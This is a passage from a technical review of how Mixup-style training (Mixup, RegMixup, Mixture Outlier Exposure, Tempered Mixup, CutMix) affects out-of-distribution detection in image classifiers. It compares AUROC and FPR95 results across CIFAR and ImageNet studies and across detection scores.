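| CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet | 86.44 | 84.02 | 90.19 | 90.01 | 89.52 |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 81.06 | 78.37 | 81.27 | 79.05 | 83.26 |
| CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 79.68 | 78.68 | 89.32 | 86.78 | 85.07 |
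| CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet | 80.99 | 80.61 | 83.13 | 82.60 | 83.40 |

With SVHN as the OOD set, RegMixup beat Mixup by 9.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.6 points on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, most of this gain recovered the 8.5 points that Mixup had lost compared with standard training. On CIFAR-100, Mixup had lost only 1 point, so nearly all of the gain was an improvement on standard training.

Across the WideResNet and a ResNet-50 tested on the same six pairs, RegMixup beat standard training in all 12 comparisons, by 0.1 to 9.6 points. The gains were smallest, at about 1 point or less, when the networks had to tell one CIFAR dataset from the other. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the ResNet-50's AUROCs for standard training and RegMixup are identical to the WideResNet's, which looks like a copying error.

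SNGP beat RegMixup by 0.98 points at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, and AugMix was also very slightly ahead, at 89.78%. SNGP was behind in the other five rows and was a less accurate classifier, with 79.2% on CIFAR-100 against 83.3% for RegMixup. Deep ensembles were stronger competitors, beating RegMixup in 8 of the 12 comparisons for OOD detection on CIFAR, although Pinto and colleagues write that RegMixup beats them in most cases.

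The ImageNet results add little because all four methods scored close to chance on ImageNet-O. The AUROC was 57.1% for RegMixup, 56.0% for standard training, 55.5% for Mixup and 53.3% for a deep ensemble.

RegMixup takes about 1.5 times as long to train as a standard network, compared with 1.2 times for Mixup, and needs no extra computation after training. A five-network ensemble needs five times the computation for both training and use, so RegMixup is an attractive choice when that is too much. After temperature scaling, RegMixup also had a lower adaptive ECE than Mixup on clean CIFAR images, although not on every corrupted test set.

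For most methods, Pinto and colleagues used a detection score based on the sum of the exponentiated logits, which was usually slightly better than entropy. That score made Mixup perform worse, so they used entropy for Mixup instead. This choice favours Mixup, so it can't explain Mixup's poor results.

It is less clear which part of RegMixup helps, because it differs from the ordinary Mixup it was compared with in both keeping unmixed images and using a much larger α. The RegMixup paper reported detection results only at the α chosen for accuracy. In an appendix experiment, adding the unmixed-image term to CutMix improved detection in only 4 of 12 comparisons, so keeping unmixed images does not reliably improve detection across mixing methods.

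### Mixing familiar images with outliers

Another approach is to train the network on examples it should not recognize. Outlier exposure, an earlier method, adds unrelated images to the training set and teaches the network to assign every class the same probability for them. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) found in *Mixture Outlier Exposure* that this worked well for OOD images very different from the training classes but not for similar ones, such as a new bird species shown to a bird classifier.

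They looked for the reason in the network's internal features. The training outliers surrounded the region where very different images fell. Images of unknown but related classes were spread more widely, often close to the familiar classes or among them, where there were few outliers. Blending a familiar image with an outlier produces training points in between:

x̃ = λ × (familiar image) + (1 − λ) × (outlier)

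ỹ = λ × (one-hot label) + (1 − λ) × (uniform distribution)

For a classifier with 90 kinds of aircraft, the target confidence is 1 for an unmixed aircraft image, 1/90 for a pure outlier and about 0.51 for an even blend of the two. Confidence should therefore fall steadily as the outlier's share of the blend grows. As in RegMixup, the training loss also has a term for unmixed familiar images.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on four datasets of aircraft, cars, butterflies and North American birds. They held out some classes of each dataset as fine-grained OOD images and used the other three datasets as coarse ones. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers normally, then fine-tuned them for ten epochs with outliers from a large collection of web images. To keep the test fair, they removed 491,000 images related to the four subjects from that collection.

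The table gives the share of OOD images rejected, which is 100% minus the FPR95. Each cell gives the value for coarse OOD images and then for fine-grained ones, averaged over three choices of held-out classes. The last three columns are changes from standard training, in percentage points.

| Familiar images | Standard training | Outlier exposure | Mixture Outlier Exposure | Mixing only familiar images |
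|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 71.2%, 21.4% | +27.6, −1.3 | +20.0, +6.1 | +8.1, +3.5 |
| Cars | 87.4%, 56.1% | +12.5, −3.6 | +12.2, +6.9 | −2.0, +3.0 |
| Butterflies | 88.5%, 32.8% | +4.9, −1.8 | +6.4, +5.7 | −0.4, +1.9 |
| Birds | 68.7%, 22.4% | +29.3, −1.0 | +17.6, +4.3 | +2.3, +2.5 |

Mixture Outlier Exposure improved detection of both kinds of OOD image on all four datasets, while plain outlier exposure slightly worsened detection of held-out classes. A version that pastes patches instead of overlaying images did at least as well on held-out classes, with gains of 4.3 to 12.8 points. Both versions also raised classification accuracy by about 1 point on average.

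Even so, fine-grained detection remained poor. With overlaid images, the detector accepted about 73% of birds from unknown species. For coarse OOD images, plain outlier exposure was clearly better on aircraft and birds, so mixing worsens detection when the unfamiliar images are very different from the known ones.

### Why this does not vindicate ordinary Mixup

The last column of the table comes from an ablation that replaced the outliers with other familiar images and used ordinary Mixup labels. Held-out classes became easier to detect on all four datasets, though by less than with outliers. Coarse detection improved only on aircraft and birds. With pasted patches, coarse detection got worse on all four datasets, by up to 12 points on cars.

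Zhang and colleagues point out that a blend of two one-hot labels always gives at least one class a probability of 50% or more. The network therefore never learns to be less than 50% certain, even about images far from every familiar class. This may explain the coarse results, but it doesn't fit the RegMixup results. RegMixup's largest gain over standard training was on SVHN, whose house numbers look nothing like the CIFAR-100 classes. Among other differences between the two experiments, RegMixup trained networks from scratch with very strong mixing, while the ablation fine-tuned already trained networks at α = 1 or 2.

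We therefore can't infer much about ordinary Mixup from the success of Mixture Outlier Exposure, because ordinary Mixup doesn't train on outliers or use labels that approach a uniform distribution. Even the ablation doesn't test ordinary Mixup, because it keeps the term for unmixed images.

The comparison by Pinto and colleagues is much more direct. Ordinary Mixup did worse than standard training in 11 of their 12 CIFAR tests, by as much as 8.5 points. They used α = 0.3, close to the 0.4 at which Thulasidasan and colleagues found better detection in 2019. A small α is therefore not enough to make Mixup safe for OOD detection.

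Simply adding outlier exposure to Mixup reduced classification accuracy by up to 10% in some tests. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to manifold intrusion. Some blends of familiar images had nearly the same internal features as the outliers, but the blends were labeled as a mix of two classes, while the outliers had labels spread evenly across all classes.

### Uniform labels without outliers

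The 50% limit can also be removed using only familiar images. Roady, Hayes and Kanan (2020), in *Improved Robustness to Open Set Inputs via Tempered Mixup*, make the label more uniform as the blend becomes more even:

label = |2λ − 1| × (Mixup label) + (1 − |2λ − 1|) / K

With ten classes and λ = 0.7, ordinary Mixup gives the two mixed classes target probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Tempered Mixup gives them 0.34 and 0.18, and gives each of the other eight 0.06. At λ = 0.5, it gives all ten 0.1. The actual training loss also has a weight that adjusts the strength of the uniform part.

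In a test with handwritten digits as the familiar images and letters as the OOD images, Tempered Mixup had an AUROC of 99.2%, compared with 91.0% for standard training and 98.9% for a method that trained on extra background images. But results on digits may not carry over to photographs. In the same study, label smoothing raised the AUROC on letters to 94.4% but lowered it from 81.1% to 72.8% when the familiar images were CIFAR-10 and the OOD images came from Tiny-ImageNet.

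Choi and Na (2023), in *Towards Reliable AI Model Deployments*, go further by blending five to ten familiar images at once and giving every blend a uniform label, which assigns equal probability to each class. One extra epoch with these blends raised the average AUROC across seven sets of OOD photographs from 91.3% to 96.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.3% to 88.0% on CIFAR-100, though accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by 1.5 points. The researchers also rotated, shifted and recoloured the blends, so the uniform label isn't the only possible cause of the gain. But the results show that a network can improve at OOD detection without outside images.

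### Later methods that use outliers

On the usual CIFAR tests, Mixture Outlier Exposure did worse than plain outlier exposure. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) measured an average FPR95 over six OOD sets of 14.5% for Mixture Outlier Exposure and 9.7% for plain outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, and 27.7% and 19.5% on CIFAR-100. This agrees with the weaker coarse results on aircraft and birds.

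The diverseMix method blends outliers with each other instead of with familiar images. The argument for it is that a detector can handle every training outlier correctly and still fail on other kinds of OOD image. Each new kind of outlier rules out some of these faulty detectors, so an upper limit on the detection error can only fall or stay the same. The proof assumes that a mixture of two different outliers belongs to neither original kind, so blending adds new kinds. Reducing the upper limit doesn't guarantee a lower error in practice, but the error also fell in the experiments. On CIFAR-100, the FPR95 was 16.3% with unmixed outliers, 12.6% with randomly mixed ones, and 8.5% when each blend leaned towards the outlier that the network still found more familiar.

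The results with aircraft and birds were reversed when 200 ImageNet classes were the familiar set and the other 800 were outliers. Mixture Outlier Exposure did better than plain outlier exposure on OOD images unlike the familiar ones (an FPR95 of 50.5% against 55.0%) and worse on similar ones (68.4% against 59.1%). A likely reason is that the 800 outlier classes already resembled the similar test images, so mixing wasn't needed to produce outliers like them.

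Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blended the logits of a familiar image and an outlier instead of their pixels. At α = 1, this alone did worse than Mixture Outlier Exposure on birds, aircraft and butterflies. They then added a penalty for any difference between the blended logits and the logits of the blended image. The AUROC on birds rose from 97.6% to 99.8%, but adding the same penalty to Mixture Outlier Exposure gave almost the same result, so the penalty seems to matter more than where the mixing happens. The penalty also reduced accuracy on birds, from 84.9% with ordinary Mixture Outlier Exposure to 81.5% with the logit version. These AUROCs are far above the 78% to 81% that Zhang and colleagues reported for unknown birds, so the two tests can't have been equally hard.

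Training on outliers can also make it harder to recognize a classifier's own mistakes on familiar images. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *OpenMix* that plain outlier exposure lowered confidence on correct predictions, which made them harder to tell from wrong ones. With a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, it raised the share of mistakes accepted from 30% to 39%, measured at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions. OpenMix also blends familiar images with outliers, but it assigns the outlier's share of the label to an extra "reject" class instead of spreading it over the familiar classes. Zhu and colleagues report that this detects mistakes better and also works well for OOD images.

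## How 56 ImageNet training recipes affect out-of-distribution detection

Earlier experiments on Mixup and OOD detection used different networks and datasets, and most tested each network with a single detection method. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) kept the network and the training dataset, ImageNet, fixed. They tested every combination of 56 training recipes and 21 detection methods on eight sets of OOD images. The Mixup network was worse at detection on average, but results from this and other studies suggest that how much worse it is, and whether it is worse at all, depends on the detection method.

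### One network and 56 recipes

All 56 classifiers in the study are ResNet-50s. One had standard training and is the baseline. Fifteen had adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to fool the network. Twenty-two used data augmentation, including Mixup, CutMix, AugMix and RegMixup. Seven first learned features by comparing images with one another, ten used modern recipes that combine many techniques, and one kept some of its filters random.

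The eight OOD sets form four groups. The near group contains unseen classes that resemble those in ImageNet. The far group contains wild species, textures and other photographs. The extreme group contains handwritten digits and small greyscale pictures of clothing, and the synthetic group contains artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor failures.

Earlier studies had often found that more accurate classifiers also detect OOD images better, but many of these studies compared networks of different designs and sizes. A larger network may do better at both tasks simply because it is larger, so accuracy and detection could be correlated even if training for accuracy did not improve detection. Each design also has its own typical pattern of activations, which affects many detection scores. Comparing networks of a single design avoids both problems.

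The study used one existing network per recipe, so a difference between two networks could be due to chance or to details such as training length. Four of the "adversarial" networks give a rough idea of how much variation to expect from chance, because one had a perturbation size of zero, which amounts to standard training, and the other three had perturbations close to zero. The average AUROCs of these four were 0.2 to 0.7 points below the baseline's, so differences of less than about a point mean little.

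### Detection gets worse above the baseline's accuracy

Among networks no more accurate than the baseline (76.19%), the more accurate ones tended to be better at detection. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.38. Most of this trend comes from adversarial training. The least accurate of these networks, at 54.6%, had an average AUROC of 70.6%, compared with 89.1% for the baseline.

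Among networks more accurate than the baseline, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08. This understates the decline because the calculation pools all detectors and all kinds of OOD image, and the large differences among them hide the trend. The nine networks above 79% accuracy had an average AUROC of 82.0%, 7 points below the baseline. The most accurate one, at 80.9%, used the TorchVision 2 recipe, which includes Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing, and had an average AUROC of 74.3%.

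Only two of the other 55 networks, AugMix (89.7%) and AutoAugment (89.5%), had a higher average AUROC than the baseline. Both recipes alter the training images but keep one-hot labels. Their advantage is too small to establish that they improve detection.

### Four families of detection scores

All 21 methods compute a score from an already trained network, but they use different parts of its computation. The last layer computes the logits v from the image's embedding (or feature vector) f as v = Wf + b, where W and b are learned weights.

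The first family uses the network's outputs. It includes the maximum softmax probability, the maximum logit and the energy score:

maximum logit = maxₖ vₖ

energy score = ln Σₖ exp(vₖ)

The energy score is a smooth version of the maximum logit. Both contain information that confidence lacks, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. For example, the logits (12, 8, 0) and (5, 1, −7) both give a confidence of 98%, but their maximum logits are 12 and 5.

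The second family measures distances between features. The nearest-neighbour score is −‖f − fₖ‖, where fₖ is the feature vector of the k-th closest training image. A familiar image should have many training images nearby, so its score should be close to zero.

GRAM belongs to a third family, which uses feature statistics. In several layers, it measures how strongly pairs of channels activate together. It then adds up how far these values fall outside the range found on training images.

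The fourth family changes the activations before computing a score, usually the energy. ReAct clips unusually high activations. Suppose a logit is the sum of four activations. A familiar image with activations 1, 1, 1 and 1 has a logit of 4, while an OOD image with 0, 0, 0 and 5 has a logit of 5, so the OOD image looks more familiar. Clipping at 2 leaves the first logit at 4 but lowers the second to 2. SCALE instead multiplies all of an image's activations by one factor, which depends on how much of the total activation is in its strongest units.

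Many of these methods have settings, such as the clipping level. Krumpl and colleagues retuned these settings for each network because the usual values suit standard training.

### Results for Mixup, CutMix and RegMixup

The table combines percentages from the main study and the appendix to *One Model, Many Behaviors*. The average AUROC and FPR95 cover all detectors and OOD sets. The maximum-logit column gives FPR95 for iNaturalist photographs of wild species, and the ReAct column appears to use the same photographs.

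| Training recipe | Accuracy | ECE | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 | Maximum logit, FPR95 | ReAct, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.19 | 3.62 | 89.07 | 42.05 | 30.62 | 16.75 |
| RegMixup | 76.69 | 2.94 | 88.14 | 45.87 | – | – |
| Mixup | 77.55 | 20.40 | 84.13 | 52.89 | 57.70 | 40.46 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 18.79 | 79.65 | 58.89 | 70.93 | 58.51 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 41.27 | 74.33 | 62.90 | 77.52 | 88.55 |

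Mixup raised accuracy by 1.4 points but lowered the average AUROC by 4.9, a drop much larger than the variation among the nearly standard networks. With the maximum logit as the score, the baseline detector would accept about 306 of every 1,000 iNaturalist photographs as in-distribution, the Mixup detector 577 and the CutMix detector 709. CutMix did more harm than Mixup here, although it had greatly improved detection in the 2019 test on CIFAR-100.

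Krumpl and colleagues do not give the α of their Mixup network, but it seems to have been trained with strong mixing. Its ECE was 20.4%, and if that was all underconfidence, its average confidence was about 57% while its accuracy was 78%. In the RegMixup tests, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with α = 0.1 had a calibration error of only 2.3%. Lighter mixing might therefore have done less harm.

RegMixup, which trains on unmixed images as well as blends, lost only about a fifth as much AUROC as Mixup. It finished 0.9 points behind the baseline, a gap only slightly larger than the differences among the nearly standard networks. In its original CIFAR tests, it had beaten standard training in all 12 comparisons. On ImageNet, RegMixup therefore looks safer than Mixup but doesn't seem to improve detection.

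### Why familiar images lose more

The appendix also describes how Mixup and CutMix changed the features of familiar images. Mixup lowered their total variance by 43% relative to the baseline network and shortened the feature vectors by 24% on average. With CutMix, the reductions were 68% and 52%. The participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the features effectively use, fell by 24% with Mixup and 14% with CutMix. Mixup hardly changed the share of activations near zero, although Krumpl and colleagues describe the features as sparser as well as compressed.

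Compression alone would not harm detection, because lowering every maximum logit by the same percentage leaves the AUROC unchanged. Detection gets worse when the maximum logits of familiar images fall by a larger percentage than those of OOD images.

In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) trained ResNet-18 networks on 200 ImageNet classes, adding ingredients of the TorchVision 2 recipe one at a time. Mixup and label smoothing each lowered the maximum logit by a larger percentage on in-distribution images than on out-of-distribution ones, and each greatly reduced the AUROC of the maximum-logit score. Longer training and image alterations that left labels unchanged made little difference.

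Xiong and colleagues proved that an unequal reduction of this kind can't raise the AUROC. They attribute the lower logits to the soft labels, which discourage certainty during training. This argument explains why the top logit falls, but not why it falls more for familiar images, which is supported by measurement. It also can't explain why CutMix's soft labels did no harm in the 2019 test.

The measurement shows how much the score fell on each kind of image, which several earlier studies of Mixup did not report.

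Across the 56 networks, OOD images were usually easier to separate from correctly classified familiar images than from misclassified ones, by about 10 points of AUROC. With Mixup and CutMix, this gap almost disappeared, which also fits the explanation that both methods remove the especially high scores that easy, familiar images otherwise receive.

### Why distances and statistics hold up better

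In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, no ingredient of the training recipe changed the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour score by more than 1 point. They argue that soft labels affect the logits more than the features.

The way the score works probably helps too. Mixup compresses the features of both training images and familiar test images, so a familiar image can still have close neighbours. GRAM also compares each image with the training images as the same network represents them. ReAct instead depends on a pattern that standard training produces, in which OOD images have activations that are lower on average but more variable. Mixup and CutMix alter this pattern, so clipping activations separates OOD images from familiar ones less well.

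The division between families has exceptions. Krumpl and colleagues found that two output-based scores, GEN and KLM, declined little or not at all as accuracy rose above the baseline. However, KLM was a weak detector on average, so its stability is little reason to use it.

### The pairing of recipe and detector

Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among possible causes. The kind of OOD image accounted for 34.22% of the variation, the training recipe alone for 9.69% and the detector alone for 7.08%. The pairing of recipe and detector accounted for another 21.05%.

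The pairing share is what remains after accounting for recipes that are generally bad for detection and detectors that are generally weak. It is large if, for example, a recipe harms ReAct but not GRAM. Without the near-OOD images, which are hard for most detectors, the pairing share rose to about a third.

SCALE had the best average rank among the 21 detectors, 5.15, but its performance varied a lot between recipes. Like ReAct, it performed at or near its best on the baseline network, the kind researchers usually use to develop and test such methods. GRAM had an average rank of 6.54 but was more consistent, with an average AUROC across recipes only 1.7 points below its baseline value. A benchmark that uses only standard networks would therefore favour methods that may fail on a network trained with Mixup.

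Krumpl and colleagues also ran a smaller check on four vision transformers, which were more accurate than the baseline ResNet-50 but no better at detection. Nearest neighbours and GRAM again performed fairly well, while methods that reshape activations got much worse. The check supports the general pattern but provides little evidence about Mixup itself, because it did not compare the same transformer with and without Mixup.

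### ECE is a poor guide to detection

ECE correlated only weakly with AUROC across all networks (−0.17). The correlation was −0.33 among the adversarially trained networks and not statistically significant among those with data augmentation. Mixup, CutMix and TorchVision 2 all had high ECE and poor detection. But SwAV, one of the networks that first learned by comparing images, had almost the same average AUROC as Mixup (84.1%) with an ECE of 2.5%, compared with Mixup's 20.4%.

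Calibration can improve without any improvement in out-of-distribution detection. Temperature scaling could correct much of the Mixup network's miscalibration, but it would not change the order of the network's maximum logits, so the AUROC of that score would stay the same.

### Gains and losses from Mixup on CIFAR-10

In a smaller study, *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues found that Mixup harmed some detectors and helped others. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without Mixup and tested them on six OOD sets: CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet, handwritten digits, SVHN, textures and scenes. The table gives averages in percent.

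| Detector | AUROC without Mixup | AUROC with Mixup | Change | FPR95 without, with Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.05 | 84.44 | −3.61 | 37.2, 78.1 |
| ODIN | 87.30 | 66.35 | −20.95 | 46.3, 88.2 |
| Energy | 88.74 | 73.40 | −15.34 | 40.7, 88.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 91.26 | 93.80 | +2.54 | 31.2, 27.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 89.55 | 91.31 | +1.76 | 41.0, 38.4 |
| Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping | 85.04 | 90.30 | +5.26 | 69.4, 36.5 |

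ODIN, a method by Liang and colleagues, combines a high temperature with small changes to each image. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from each class's average, adjusted for the features' spread.

Whether Mixup appears to help or harm out-of-distribution detection can depend on the detection score. On SVHN, Mixup lowered the AUROC of the energy score from 85.4% to 55.4%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, but raised the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour score from 93.5% to 96.0%. The metric also affects how large the harm appears. For softmax confidence, Mixup lowered AUROC by less than 4 points but more than doubled FPR95.

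Mixup reduces detection performance more with energy than with softmax confidence. This agrees with the RegMixup study, which switched to entropy for its Mixup networks because an energy-type score made them look worse. The two 2019 experiments both used softmax confidence, so the choice of detector can't explain their conflicting results.

Choi and colleagues propose a rival score called Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping. Their network outputs a size and a direction, and the direction should be a vector of length 1. The score is the difference between the vector's actual length and 1, multiplied by the size. They argue that blended labels teach the network directions between the classes, so that uncertain images get vectors with lengths other than 1.

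They had an interest in showing that Mixup suits their score better than others, so the gains for nearest neighbours and the Mahalanobis distance are more convincing than the gain for their own score, because they count against that claim. Their score also had more room to improve than the others in the table, and with Mixup it was still 3.5 points behind nearest neighbours. The size of its gain is uncertain too, because the text gives 6.38 points and the table gives 5.26.

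The result for fDBD, a score based on distances to the boundaries between classes, also looks like an error. Its AUROC fell from 76.3% to 20.5% with Mixup, but fDBD was one of the most stable methods in the ImageNet study, so an implementation problem seems more likely than a real effect of this size.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) provides some support from CIFAR-100, also with a ResNet-18. It uses a joint error measure that covers both wrong answers on familiar images and OOD images that the model accepts. Switching from softmax confidence to nearest neighbours lowered the measure's two reported values by 3% and 11% for Mixup and by 16% and 27% for CutMix. For AugMix, which keeps one-hot labels, the reductions were 3% and 6%.

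### Changing the detector or the last layer

For heavily regularized networks, Krumpl and colleagues recommend using methods based on distances or feature statistics, or testing several detectors on the network itself. For an existing Mixup network, a nearest-neighbour detector is a sensible first choice. It has to store and search the features of training images, which makes it slower. Choi and colleagues measured 0.51 to 0.66 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 for softmax confidence.

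Xiong and colleagues offer a way to keep using logits. Their method, AugDelete, freezes all but the last layer of the trained network and retrains that layer without Mixup or label smoothing. It computes the features of the training images only once, so it takes far less computation than retraining the whole network. AugDelete improved detection for several convolutional networks and transformers trained with the TorchVision 2 recipe, and their accuracy stayed about the same.
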